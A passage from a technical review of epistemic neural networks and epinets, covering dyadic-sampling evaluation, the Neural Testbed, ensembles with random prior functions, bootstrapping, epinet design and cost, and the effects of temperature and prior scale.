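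Proposition 2 shows why repeating just one anchor, though simpler, is not enough. An agent that ignores which coin it is looking at might assume that a single unknown bias governs every toss. Its joint prediction for repeated tosses of one coin is exactly right, so it gets the best possible score at any order. But after five heads from one coin, it assigns a probability of 6/7 to heads from a different coin, when the correct value is 1/2. A second anchor exposes this mistake, so a good score requires a model to link its predictions for copies of the same input but not for unrelated inputs.

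Osband and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large random ones. For example, suppose three yes-or-no questions always have an even number of "yes" answers but are otherwise random. Any two of the answers look like independent coin tosses, yet together they determine the third. Because dyadic sampling only tests pairs, it cannot distinguish a model that has learned this rule from one that has not.

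Osband and colleagues reply that most problems are not like this. In a Gaussian process, a standard model of random functions, the means and the correlations between pairs determine the whole distribution, so a model that is accurate on all pairs is also accurate on larger sets. Neural networks are not exactly Gaussian processes, so this is only a reason to expect that pairs are usually enough for them.

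Testing more than two anchors takes little compute. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) extends the method to any number of anchors and to larger batches. For each draw, its code computes the log probability of each anchor's label once and multiplies it by the number of copies, so extra copies require no more computation. Two anchors and ten places are still a common choice. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), for instance, uses ten places for regression.

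Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling tests only how well a model updates on two fixed examples. They prefer to duplicate a whole dataset and use the model's predictions to select which examples to train it on. A model with poor joint predictions would lead to repeated selection of the same example, because its predictions would not reflect that the other copies add no information after the first. This test is closer to real use than dyadic sampling, but it requires repeated training, and its results depend on the quality of the selection rule as well as the predictions.

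### The Neural Testbed

The *Neural Testbed* generates artificial classification problems. For each problem, the code creates a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and random weights. It then draws random inputs and samples one of two labels for each, using the probabilities that the network assigns. A learning method trains on some of these examples and predicts the labels of new ones.

The original version used two-dimensional inputs, training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples and three noise levels. The 2022 version with dyadic sampling covers 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 training examples per dimension (2 to 100,000 in total). It has three noise levels and five random problems for each setting, or 180 problems altogether. In 100 dimensions, the methods' scores did not differ significantly on random batches of ten but differed clearly on dyadic batches, where the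 ranking was much the same as on random batches in two dimensions.

Developers cannot overfit to a fixed test set when the problems are artificial, since the code can always generate more data. But artificial problems may be unrepresentative. To check this, Osband and colleagues changed the generating network's width, from 5 to 100 units, and its activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. The methods' joint scores remained highly correlated across these changes, while their marginal scores did not and were even negatively correlated for some pairs of generators.

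The researchers also tested whether the scores predict the quality of decisions. They ran six of the seven methods with Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps in a bandit game with 1,000 actions in a 50-dimensional space. They left out the seventh method, which had the best joint score, because it needed too much computation. Joint scores from the two-dimensional problems correlated strongly with regret in the game, but marginal scores had no significant correlation with it.

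This correlation is useful support for the metric, but it is based on only six methods. Four had joint scores between 1.35 and 1.38, while the other two scored 1.11 and 1.02, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between these two groups. Members of the same team had also developed the two better methods earlier for exploration, so those methods may have had other advantages in a bandit game.

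The team tested the methods on real data from ten public datasets. Seven contained small images, such as handwritten characters, clothes and the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. The others covered iris flowers, wine quality and credit risk. The researchers tuned all seven methods separately for each dataset and training set size. Marginal losses did not differ significantly between methods, but dyadic losses did. The correlation between dyadic losses and Testbed scores was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The result held when the researchers trained the methods on the full datasets, and for each dataset individually except iris, where it was not statistically significant.

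So a method's dyadic score on artificial problems is a good guide to its dyadic score on small real ones. Both scores use the same metric, so their correlation cannot show that the metric measures the right thing. This evidence also doesn't extend to large models, because the team chose datasets that suit a small two-layer network and left out ImageNet and language.

### The trouble with repeating one label

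Most real datasets have one label per input, and dyadic sampling repeats that label each time it repeats the input. Suppose the test repeats two images to make a batch of ten, and a network gives the correct label for each image a probability of 0.7. If its joint prediction treats all ten labels as independent, its joint log loss is −10 × ln 0.7 = 3.57 nats. If its joint prediction gives all copies of an image the same label, only two labels are uncertain, and the loss is −2 × ln 0.7 = 0.71 nats. The marginal predictions are the same in both cases.

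If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, averaged over draws of the index, the probability it gives to several copies of an image all having that label cannot exceed p. It reaches p only if every draw gives the label a probability of 0 or 1. For any given marginal predictions, a model therefore scores best by treating all of its uncertainty as epistemic, even on images that people would disagree about.

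Labeling each copy separately could reverse the result. Suppose 70% of people would choose a certain label for each image, and a different person labels each copy. Independent predictions are then correct, with an expected loss of 6.11 nats for the ten labels. The fully tied predictions have an infinite loss if any two people disagree about the same image, which happens for 83% of images with five copies.

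An ordinary classifier could exploit the repetition without learning anything new by drawing one label at random for each distinct image, using its usual probabilities, and reusing that label for every copy. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that such a "cheating" agent is conceivable and describe dyadic sampling as a unit test, a basic check that a good model should pass.

*Augmented dyadic sampling* randomly crops and flips each copy of an image, so that no two are identical. A model then has to recognise that the copies show the same thing. On ImageNet, losses were higher than with exact copies, but the comparison between epinets, ensembles and single networks gave the same result. The epinet's good results therefore probably don't depend on exact repetition. But every cropped copy keeps the original label, so a model still scores better by treating all its uncertainty as epistemic.

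For the ten datasets, Osband and colleagues defend the repeated label by arguing that the labels contain little randomness. A simple network classifies the held-out examples with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly random. This argument is reasonable for handwritten digits, but less so for wine quality, where tastes differ, or credit risk, where luck plays a part.

Easy images barely affect the score, so high average accuracy does not resolve the issue either. If a network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 on both anchors, tying the copies together improves the loss by only 0.08 nats. At a probability of 0.7, the improvement is 2.85 nats. The metric therefore depends mostly on the uncertain images, which are also the ones people are most likely to disagree about.

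Repeating the label makes sense if a project will obtain just one label for each image and keep it. That label is then a fixed fact, and looking it up removes any uncertainty about it. However, the score cannot show whether a model distinguishes an ambiguous image from one it has not learned to recognise, which was the original motivation in the rabbit-and-duck example.

### Scores that use several labels per input

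A direct remedy is to score a model against the range of answers that people give. Dwaracherla and colleagues do something like this in their work on language models. They still repeat two queries, but compute the joint loss from the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to another, rather than from a single fixed label. A simulator supplies these probabilities. With real people, researchers would have to collect several answers to each query.

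Even two labels per input are informative. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) considers models that output both a probability and a variance, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Among inputs with the same output,

total variance = average variance of the labels of each input + variance of the true probability between inputs.

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a group of images, and 70% of the labels are "yes". The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If two people disagree about 20% of the images, the aleatoric part is half of that, or 0.10, which leaves 0.11 as epistemic. A model with *second-order calibration* would report an epistemic variance of 0.11. A model that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic would report 0.21, an error that can be detected from the paired labels.

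Second-order calibration is equivalent to calibration on pairs of answers, which Johnson and colleagues use. For yes-or-no questions, they can also use paired answers to construct confidence intervals for the true probability, even if the model is badly calibrated. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to more than two answers per input and show that if a model has full *higher-order calibration*, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction.

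These methods solve the repeated-label problem, but like tests with one anchor, they compare only labels of the same input and do not test connections between different inputs. The agent that assumes one shared bias for every coin would pass, since it predicts repeated tosses of any single coin perfectly. A more complete test would use two anchors and collect several independent labels for each. The published ImageNet scores for epinets use one label per image.

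### Scoring correlations directly

Wang and colleagues instead try to remove the influence of marginal predictions. Their *cross-normalised log-likelihood* replaces each model's means and variances with those of a reference model, keeping only its correlations. They also use the reference model to select batches of strongly correlated inputs, so that there are correlations to measure. Each model serves as the reference in turn to avoid favouring one.

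On artificial data, where the true correlations are known, this score agreed well with a direct comparison between estimated and true correlations. It also agreed with performance in *transductive active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the training examples most informative about a known set of test inputs. After one round of selection, performance correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy of the estimated correlations. The score's main limitation is that it assumes Gaussian predictions, so it does not apply directly to classifiers.

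On eight real regression datasets, ensembles of 100 networks had the second-best average rank of the seven methods, and MC dropout had the worst, although its marginal predictions were good. The *Neural Testbed* reports less favourable results for ordinary ensembles, whose joint score of 1.36 was hardly better than a single network's 1.37 and slightly worse than dropout's 1.35. The two studies used different tasks and metrics, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

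## The epistemic index, ensembles and prior functions

An *epistemic neural network* (ENN) consists of a function f(x, z) and a *reference distribution*. The function takes an input x and an epistemic index z, which is sampled from the reference distribution, and outputs a score for each label. The index might be a whole number from 1 to K, with every value equally likely, or a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes the network's weights but not the reference distribution.

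For a joint prediction, the program multiplies the class probabilities at a shared z and then averages over z, as in the scoring formula above. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and two people label the rabbit-or-duck drawing. A network that gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5 at both values of z gives every pair of labels 0.25, as for the ambiguous drawing. A network that gives "rabbit" a probability of 1 at +1 and 0 at −1 gives each matching pair 0.5 and each mixed pair 0. Both networks have a marginal prediction of 0.5. The labels have to share z because both networks would give every pair 0.25 if the program drew a new z for each label.

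The index can also link different inputs. Suppose the network labels one drawing "rabbit" and another "duck" when the index z is +1, and swaps the labels when z is −1. Its joint prediction then assigns probability 1 to exactly one of them being a rabbit. But a two-valued index cannot represent complete ignorance of two unrelated facts. Each possible set of fixed answers needs its own value of z, so n yes-or-no facts need 2ⁿ values. Ten ensemble particles are too few for even four such facts, which have 16 possible sets of answers.

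### Older methods as ENNs

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes an ensemble in this form by letting z be a whole number from 1 to K and f(x, z) the output of particle z. A conventional network is also an ENN, since f may ignore z, so being an ENN does not guarantee good joint predictions.

For dropout, z is the pattern of switched-off units, and the same pattern has to apply to every input in a batch. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that copying the whole training set many times leaves the spread of dropout's predictions unchanged, though epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence grows. They admit that the result is somewhat contrived. It assumes that training minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty, and copying the data would not change that objective for other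 methods either. Dropout's specific problem is that the share of units it switches off does not depend on the data.

A *hypermodel* uses the index z to generate the weights of another network, the base network. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studies the linear version, in which the weights are a + Bz. Here z is a list of Gaussian numbers, and the vector a and the matrix B are learned in training. For a base network with a million weights and an index of ten numbers, a and B together contain 11 million numbers. An ensemble of 11 particles also contains 11 million, but the hypermodel gives a different network for every z. A longer index allows more varied networks but adds more numbers to train. Representing every Gaussian distribution over the weights would require a million numbers in z and a trillion in B.

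Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that linear hypermodels of neural networks can represent essentially any distribution over functions. A linear hypermodel is enough because the base network is nonlinear. The hypermodel can feed z into the base network through the biases (the constants added at each unit), and a large enough network can then compute almost any function of x and z. The theorem does not show that training will find the right function. The researchers also leave open whether a *hypernetwork*, which generates the weights with a neural network instead of a linear formula, would learn faster or need less computation.

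### How ENNs differ from Bayesian networks

Every draw from a Bayesian neural network is the same base network with different weights. The same is true of ensembles, dropout and hypermodels. An ENN *defined with respect to* a base network must be able to reproduce any function the base network can compute, but its output may also vary in ways that no choice of base weights could produce.

Theorem 3 in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, by Osband and colleagues, states that every Bayesian neural network has an equivalent ENN with the same base network, but some ENNs have no equivalent Bayesian neural network. Two networks are equivalent here if they give the same joint predictions for all inputs.

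For the first half, let z contain as many random numbers as the base network has weights. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map can turn these numbers into a draw from any distribution over the weights, much as a program can turn a uniform random number into the roll of a loaded die. The ENN applies this map to z, then runs the base network on x with the resulting weights.

One counterexample is enough to prove the second half. Suppose a linear base network has output θ·x and an ENN has output θ·x + cz. When x = 0, the base network outputs 0 whatever its weights, while the ENN's output varies with z, so no distribution over θ can reproduce the ENN's output.

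This half of the theorem shows rather little, because ENNs and Bayesian networks differ as classes only while the base network stays fixed. If the base network had one more weight, a constant offset, a Gaussian distribution over that weight would reproduce the ENN exactly. Counting z among the weights of a larger base network also turns any other ENN into a Bayesian network. In practice, the definition lets designers put the randomness in a separate component and leave the base network unchanged, as the epinet does.

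### Why separately trained networks agree too much

Random starting weights create little disagreement between an ensemble's particles. In linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they create none, because the loss has a single minimum and every particle converges to it. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) use this as a basic check in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*.

Deep networks have many minima, so their particles differ, but often not by enough where data are missing. For example, if an agent has only received rewards of zero, all its particles may predict zero everywhere, including in places it has never visited. Larger initial weights would spread the predictions out, but they would make training impractically slow.

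The remedy that Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 is to add a fixed random network to each particle:

1. Create a trainable network with ordinary starting weights.
2. Make a randomly altered copy of the training data for this particle.
3. Draw a second network with random weights and freeze it. This is the particle's *prior function*.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of the two outputs fits the altered data.
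5. Use the sum for predictions.

Suppose the correct output for a training input is 3, and the prior functions of two particles output 2 and −1 there. If we ignore the alterations to the data, the trainable networks learn to output 1 and 4, so both sums are 3. Now suppose the prior functions output 5 and −4 at an input far from the training data. The trainable networks have not been trained to offset these values there, so the two sums will usually differ.

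In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior, provided the designer knows the noise variance and the correct prior. In the simplest case, one unknown number has a prior variance of 1 and is measured n times with a noise variance of 1, so its posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). Each particle adds fresh noise to the measurements and averages them with one draw from the prior. The prior draws contribute 1/(n + 1)² to the variance between particles and the added noise contributes n/(n + 1)², which sum to 1/(n + 1).

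| Measurements | Correct variance | From prior draws | From added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

All the variation comes from the prior draws before any data arrive, and nearly all of it comes from the added noise once there are many measurements, though this is not guaranteed for deep networks.

### Bootstrapping and uneven noise

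*Bootstrapping* means training each particle on a randomly altered version of the data, as in step 2. For regression, this can mean adding noise to the labels. For classification, each example can get a random weight, such as 2 for about half of them and 0 for the rest. Each particle keeps the same alterations throughout training. Hypermodels have no separate particles, so each example gets a fixed random vector that determines how the noise on its label changes with z.

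Researchers had disagreed about whether bootstrapping helps. According to Dwaracherla and colleagues, this depends on how much the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. If the ratio is the same for every input, larger prior functions can be enough without bootstrapping. In the table, multiplying the variance of the prior draws by n + 1 gives the correct total without added noise, although the factor has to change as data accumulate.

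One factor cannot correct every variance when some quantities are harder to measure than others. Suppose two unknown numbers are each measured 99 times, with a noise variance of 1 for the first and 11 for the second. The correct remaining variances are 0.01 and 0.1. Prior draws alone give 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first needs a factor of 100 and the second a factor of 10. The best single factor is 55, which gives 0.0055 and 0.55. The KL divergence from the correct distribution is then 0.55 nats. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the same value as the minimum for any ensemble without bootstrapping whose average prediction is correct. All these figures would be the same if the noise were equal but the first number were measured 99 times and the second 9 times.

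The experiments mostly fit this account. On the *Neural Testbed*, bootstrapping did not improve ensembles with prior functions when the researchers tuned the settings separately for each problem, but it did help when all problems had to share the same settings. The researchers then flipped 25% of the training labels in one of the two classes, which made some labels much less reliable than others. Bootstrapping now improved joint predictions even with separate tuning, but made no significant difference to marginal ones. The gain was mainly on medium-sized training sets, because the prior dominates when there are few examples and little uncertainty remains when there are many.

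Bootstrapping can also make predictions worse. In ensembles of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out about half of the images for each particle worsened both marginal and joint predictions. The researchers suspect this happened because the ensemble was small and the labels were reliable. When they moved 25% of the labels in five of the ten classes to the other five, leaving out 10% or 25% of the images clearly improved joint predictions, while prior functions barely helped.

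### Ensembles with and without priors

In the original *Neural Testbed* comparison by Osband and colleagues, an ensemble with prior functions had a joint score of 1.02, and a linear hypermodel with prior functions had a score of 1.11. The ordinary ensemble scored worse, at 1.36, although its marginal predictions were about as good. Adding prior functions to the ensemble therefore closed 83% of the gap between the ordinary ensemble and the best method tested. The advantage of prior functions also grew with the number of inputs predicted jointly.

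The comparison favors prior functions because the researchers drew them from the same process that generated the test problems. With real data, that process is unknown. The ensemble with prior functions could also use bootstrapping, so the priors may not account for all of the improvement.

The CIFAR-10 results partly address the first objection. Dwaracherla and colleagues used small random convolutional networks as prior functions, although such networks do not generate the labels of photographs. Joint predictions still improved greatly, and marginal predictions hardly changed. The benefit was larger with 100 particles than with ten. However, the test repeated one recorded label per image, which favours particles that disagree.

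Evidence from exploration does not depend on that score. In one of the 2018 experiments, an agent had to make N correct moves in a row to reach the only reward, and each move carried a small penalty. Random exploration would take about 2ᴺ attempts. Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 particles on chains of up to 60 moves, and only the version with prior functions succeeded on long chains. An alternative that penalised each particle for moving away from its random starting weights brought little or no benefit, although the two approaches are equivalent in linear regression. The researchers suggest that a penalty spread over so many weights has little effect on the network's output.

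*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* tested prior functions on inputs with up to 100 dimensions and found that the range of training set sizes where they help grows with the input dimension. In the earlier, two-dimensional *Neural Testbed*, they had made a significant difference only with 30 or fewer training examples, which suggested that they were irrelevant to large problems. Osband and colleagues detected the effect of dimension by using dyadic sampling instead of random test batches, which had hidden it. The effect probably arises because the same number of examples leaves far more of a high-dimensional space empty, so particles can differ more.

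It is unclear how far this trend extends to large models trained on real data. *Neural Testbed* inputs vary equally in every direction, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so photographs effectively vary in fewer directions than they have pixels. Prior functions also don't reduce the resources an ensemble needs.

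## How an epinet is built and trained

An epinet keeps the prior function but needs only one full-sized *base network*, whose scores it adjusts by amounts that change with the epistemic index. In the main example from Osband and colleagues, the base is ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the task is to choose among the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. A prediction for one photograph works as follows:

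1. ResNet-50 processes the photograph once. It outputs a score for each label, and its last hidden layer outputs 2,048 numbers, called *features*, that summarise the image.
2. The program draws an index z, which consists of 30 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. A small trainable network takes the features and the index as inputs. It has one hidden layer of 50 units and outputs a table of 30 × 1,000 numbers. Multiplying each row by the matching number in z and adding up the rows gives one adjustment per label.
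4. The prior function, whose random weights never change, gives a second set of adjustments for the same z.
5. The program adds both sets of adjustments to ResNet-50's scores, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

As a formula,

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(sg[φ(x)], z) + σᴾ(sg[φ(x)], z).

Here μ(x) stands for the base network's scores, φ(x) for its features, σᴸ for the trainable part and σᴾ for the prior function. The symbol sg marks a *stop-gradient*, which affects only training. The trainable part is σᴸ(φ, z) = mlp([φ, z])ᵀz, where mlp is the small network that outputs the table.

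Suppose there are only two labels, and the base network gives "cat" a score of 1.0 and "dog" a score of 0, which makes the probability of a cat 0.73. For one draw of z, the trainable part adds 0.3 to "cat" and −0.5 to "dog", while the prior adds −0.9 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". The totals are 0.4 and −0.2, so the probability of a cat for this draw is 0.65. Another draw might give 0.92. The program runs the base network only once per photograph, however many draws it makes.

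The ImageNet prior is the sum of two parts. One has the same design as the trainable network but different random weights. The other is a set of 30 small convolutional networks, one for each number in z, that take the photograph as input rather than the features.

If z is zero, all the adjustments are zero and the prediction is the base network's. Doubling z need not double the adjustment, because z is also an input to the network that produces the table. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which includes epinets in its comparison, describes the adjustment as linear in z, which would be true if the table depended only on the features.

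### Freezing the base or training it too

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues froze the weights of a trained ResNet and trained only the epinet. On the *Neural Testbed*, they trained a small base network and its epinet together.

The stop-gradient matters only in the second case, since it changes nothing when the base is frozen. Training computes how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, and the stop-gradient makes this computation treat the features as constants. The epinet's weights then adapt to the base network's features without those features adapting to suit the epinet. The two parts are still not fully separate, because the base learns through its own scores and the loss depends on the sum of those scores and the epinet's adjustments.

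Osband and colleagues justify the stop-gradient empirically, reporting that training with it more reliably produces models that do well on new data. *E-PINNs* (Nair, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), which adds epinets to networks that solve differential equations, gives the reason that the stop-gradient prevents information in the trained predictions from leaking into the prior. The paper supports both training arrangements and notes that adding an epinet afterwards suits people who already have a trained network.

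In the recommendation system described in *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), large networks summarise users and items, and a small network on top predicts reactions such as likes and shares. The small network, as well as the epinet, receives the summaries through a stop-gradient, so training either one does not alter them.

### The training algorithm

The loss for one example with label y and one draw of the index is the ordinary log loss plus a penalty on large weights, known as *weight decay*:

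loss = −ln(probability that f(x, z) gives to y) + λ × (sum of squared weights).

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Draw several values of the index.
3. Compute the loss for every combination of an example and an index value, and average.
4. Change the trainable weights slightly in the direction that reduces this average.

On ImageNet, step 2 used five index values. For data with uneven noise, Osband and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, in which the training step skips an example whenever c·z falls below a threshold, where c is that example's fixed random vector. They did not use bootstrapping on ImageNet, whose labels they consider reliable. DeepMind has released the code and a trained ImageNet epinet.

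### Why single-input training can work

This loss has no term for joint predictions. Log loss is convex in the scores, so replacing the scores from different values of the index z with their average would lower the training loss or leave it unchanged. An epinet with no prior function could therefore fit the training data best by producing the same scores for every z.

The variation comes from the prior function. As in an ensemble, the trainable part learns to offset the prior on the training examples but usually not far from them. Two inputs with similar features get similar adjustments at each z, which links their labels in the joint prediction.

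The loss alone does not guarantee that this variation survives training. On ImageNet, the trainable network could cancel the matching part of the prior on every image by copying that part's weights and reversing the sign of the last layer. Training is unlikely to find that solution because it starts from unrelated random weights, penalises large weights and stops fairly early. Good joint predictions therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the loss.

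The trainable part can offset the convolutional piece only to the extent that the features determine the convolutional networks' outputs, because it receives only the features and z. With 50 hidden units, it cannot do so exactly across more than a million training images, so some variation with z must remain even on those images.

### Theorem 4 and a case worked by hand

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the distribution of predictions from an epinet trained this way converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the number of entries in z grows (Theorem 4). The theorem assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, and that the unknown weights have a Gaussian prior. The base network and both parts of the epinet are also linear. Training adds σcᵢ·z to each label yᵢ, where σ² is the noise variance and cᵢ is a random vector of length 1. It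 then minimises the squared error with a weight penalty that matches the true noise and prior variances.

The simplest case has one unknown weight and three observations, all at x = 1. The noise variance and prior variance are both 1. As in the ensemble example, the exact posterior variance is 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4. The posterior mean is (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4.

The epinet's prediction at x = 1 is ζ + (η + P₀)·z. Here ζ is the base network's weight, η is the trainable vector and P₀ is the prior's fixed random vector, also of length 1. Averaged over z, the training loss splits into two parts that can be minimised separately:

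- The part for ζ is the sum of (ζ − yᵢ)² over the three observations, plus ζ². Its minimum is at ζ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4, the exact posterior mean.
- The part for η is the sum of |η + P₀ − cᵢ|² over the three observations, plus |η|². Its minimum is at η = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 3P₀)/4.

Adding P₀ to η gives (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + P₀)/4. Since z is standard Gaussian, the variance of the prediction is the squared length of this vector:

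variance = |c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + P₀|² / 16.

The squared length of the sum of four unit vectors is 4 plus twice the sum of their six pairwise dot products. In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot products are close to zero and the variance is close to 4/16 = 1/4.

With few dimensions the variance can be far off. If z is a single number, every vector is +1 or −1, and the epinet's variance is 0 with probability 3/8, 1/4 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/8. The average is right at any dimension, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the dimension:

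| Numbers in the index | Correct variance | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 (as on the *Neural Testbed*) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 30 (as on ImageNet) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

As with ensembles, the added noise is essential. Without the c vectors, the variance would be 1/16, a quarter of the correct value. The ImageNet epinet was trained without this noise, so even a linear version of it would not meet the theorem's conditions.

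### What the theorem leaves open

A linear epinet on a linear base is equivalent to a linear hypermodel, since ζ·x + zᵀηx = (ζ + ηᵀz)·x. The theorem therefore confirms that the method works where an older one already did, and Osband and colleagues call it a sanity check. It does not cover nonlinear networks, training that stops before reaching the minimum, or unknown noise and prior variances.

A fixed index dimension also limits the uncertainty an epinet can represent when there are many weights. With 2,048 features and 30 index numbers, the predictions of a linear epinet with one output can vary in at most 30 independent directions, so it would represent no uncertainty in the other 2,018 or more. The nonlinear epinet used in practice does not have this exact limit, but all of its variation still comes from 30 random numbers.

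The result does not hold for classification, even with linear models. In the NeurIPS 2023 version of the paper, Osband and colleagues added a linear epinet to logistic regression with two-dimensional inputs and compared its uncertainty with that of a slow sampling method that should come close to the exact posterior. The two uncertainty maps looked broadly alike but differed significantly, because a linear epinet treats uncertainty about the weights as Gaussian, while yes-or-no labels make the true posterior lopsided. The researchers expect nonlinear epinets to do better, which is plausible, but no theorem shows it, so the case for epinets on deep networks rests on experiments.

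### Size and computing cost

The trainable part of the ImageNet epinet has 2,048 + 30 = 2,078 inputs. Including a constant for each unit, its size is

- hidden layer: (2,078 + 1) × 50 = 103,950 weights
- output layer: (50 + 1) × 30 × 1,000 = 1,530,000 weights

or 1.63 million in total. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million, so the trainable part is about 6% of its size. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), which uses the same kind of epinet, calls both parts "several orders of magnitude smaller" than the base. That is an overstatement. The trainable part is 16 times smaller than ResNet-50, and about 40 times smaller than ResNet-200, the largest base in the experiments.

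The frozen prior also takes up memory. The part that matches the trainable network has another 1.63 million weights. For the usual 224 × 224 pixel photographs, the 30 convolutional networks add between 2.3 and 6.2 million more, depending on how they treat the edges of the image. The whole epinet is then between 22% and 37% of the size of ResNet-50, which agrees with Osband and colleagues' statement that the combined model is smaller than two ensemble particles.

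Most of the trainable weights are in the output layer, whose size is proportional to the number of labels times the index dimension. The same design with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 1,000 labels would need about 77 million weights in that layer. But a large base network does not need a large epinet. For the smallest *Neural Testbed* problems, the trainable part is half the size of the base.

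Training the epinet takes only about 3% of the computation that went into training the base, ResNet-50. The researchers trained ResNet-50 for 90 *epochs*, or passes through the training images, and the epinet for nine. Because the base is frozen, epinet training also skips computing how the loss depends on ResNet-50's weights, which usually accounts for about two thirds of the work.

Prediction takes more computation, because the ImageNet results average over 1,000 draws of the index. Each draw takes about 3.2 million multiplications in the trainable network and its frozen counterpart, so 1,000 draws take 3.2 billion, compared with roughly 4 billion for one pass through ResNet-50. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' report that the epinet accounts for less than half of the total, even with 1,000 draws. The total is less than two passes through the base network, while an ensemble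 of 100 particles needs 100 passes. The draws can run in parallel, and on large modern chips they may add no delay. An agent that uses Thompson sampling needs only one draw per decision, which adds almost no computation.

### Which settings matter

Osband and colleagues varied one setting at a time on both the *Neural Testbed* and ImageNet. They trained the base network and epinet together on the Testbed, and used a frozen ResNet-50 as the base on ImageNet.

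| Setting | *Neural Testbed* | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| More numbers in the index | Better marginal and joint predictions (4 to 12) | Better joint predictions, but not necessarily better marginal ones (10 to 40) |
| Scale of the prior function | Smaller is better for marginal predictions; too small or too large harms joint ones | Both quickly get worse if it is too large |
| Weight decay | Sensitive; very low and very high values both do harm | Fairly robust; a high value helps joint predictions and slightly harms marginal ones |
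| More hidden layers in the epinet | Little effect | A second layer made both worse |
| More index draws per training step | Not varied | Little effect (1 to 16) |
| Colder temperature | Not varied | Much better joint predictions |

Of these settings, the scale of the prior affects results the most. On ImageNet, the joint log loss was a little over 4 with the default scale of 1. When the part of the prior that matches the trainable network was set to its largest scales, the joint loss rose to around 8 and the marginal loss rose from roughly 0.9 to more than 2. The scale of the convolutional part had less effect. On the *Neural Testbed*, the researchers adjusted the prior scale and weight decay to the number of training examples and the noise level of each group of problems, but the noise level of a new dataset is usually unknown.

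The researchers varied one setting at a time, so the results don't show how settings interact. They suspect, for example, that a second hidden layer would have helped after more tuning.

### The effect of temperature

*Temperature* is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1, called cold, makes every draw more confident. Osband and colleagues applied temperature after training and found that values down to 0.5 improved predictions. Joint log loss improved by far the most, falling from about 5 to about 4.

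Part of this gain probably comes from the way the test works. Suppose that for a photograph with two possible labels, half of the draws score the correct label 2 points above the other and half score it 1 point below. The test repeats the photograph five times with the same label. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles both gaps:

| Temperature | Correct label's probability, by draw | Marginal log loss | Joint log loss, five copies |
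|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 or 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 or 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The joint loss falls by 41%, although the marginal loss rises and the model has learned nothing new. The colder temperature has replaced uncertainty within each draw with disagreement between draws, which lowers the joint loss under dyadic sampling with one recorded label.

Another likely cause is the researchers' use of label smoothing in training. It gives a little weight to every wrong label, which tends to make networks underconfident, and a lower temperature corrects this. That would explain why marginal predictions also improved in the actual experiment. The researchers tuned the temperature of the comparison ResNets too, so tuning did not benefit only the epinet. But a sizeable part of any joint score depends on temperature, which can be changed after training, so comparisons of joint loss are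 informative only if the temperature has been tuned for every method.

### Choosing the prior function

Later users have mostly copied the default scale. Nair and colleagues set it to 1 "for simplicity", and *LoRA-Ensemble* also uses 1. The scale determines the model's initial uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect the same value to suit differential equations and photographs.

One possible remedy is to rescale the uncertainty after training. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that in Bayesian neural networks, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty is highly sensitive to the choice of prior. It proposes multiplying each kind of uncertainty by its own factor, which adds negligible computation. An epinet equivalent would use one factor for the adjustments that depend on z and another for the temperature. This could correct the overall amount of variation, but not its pattern, such as which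 inputs have predictions that vary together.

The pattern depends on the design of the prior. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, point out that the usual random prior is close to piecewise linear in the features. This can be a poor match for rough quantities, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Their alternative is to train the prior before freezing it:

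1. Choose a random process that produces plausible functions, such as a Gaussian process.
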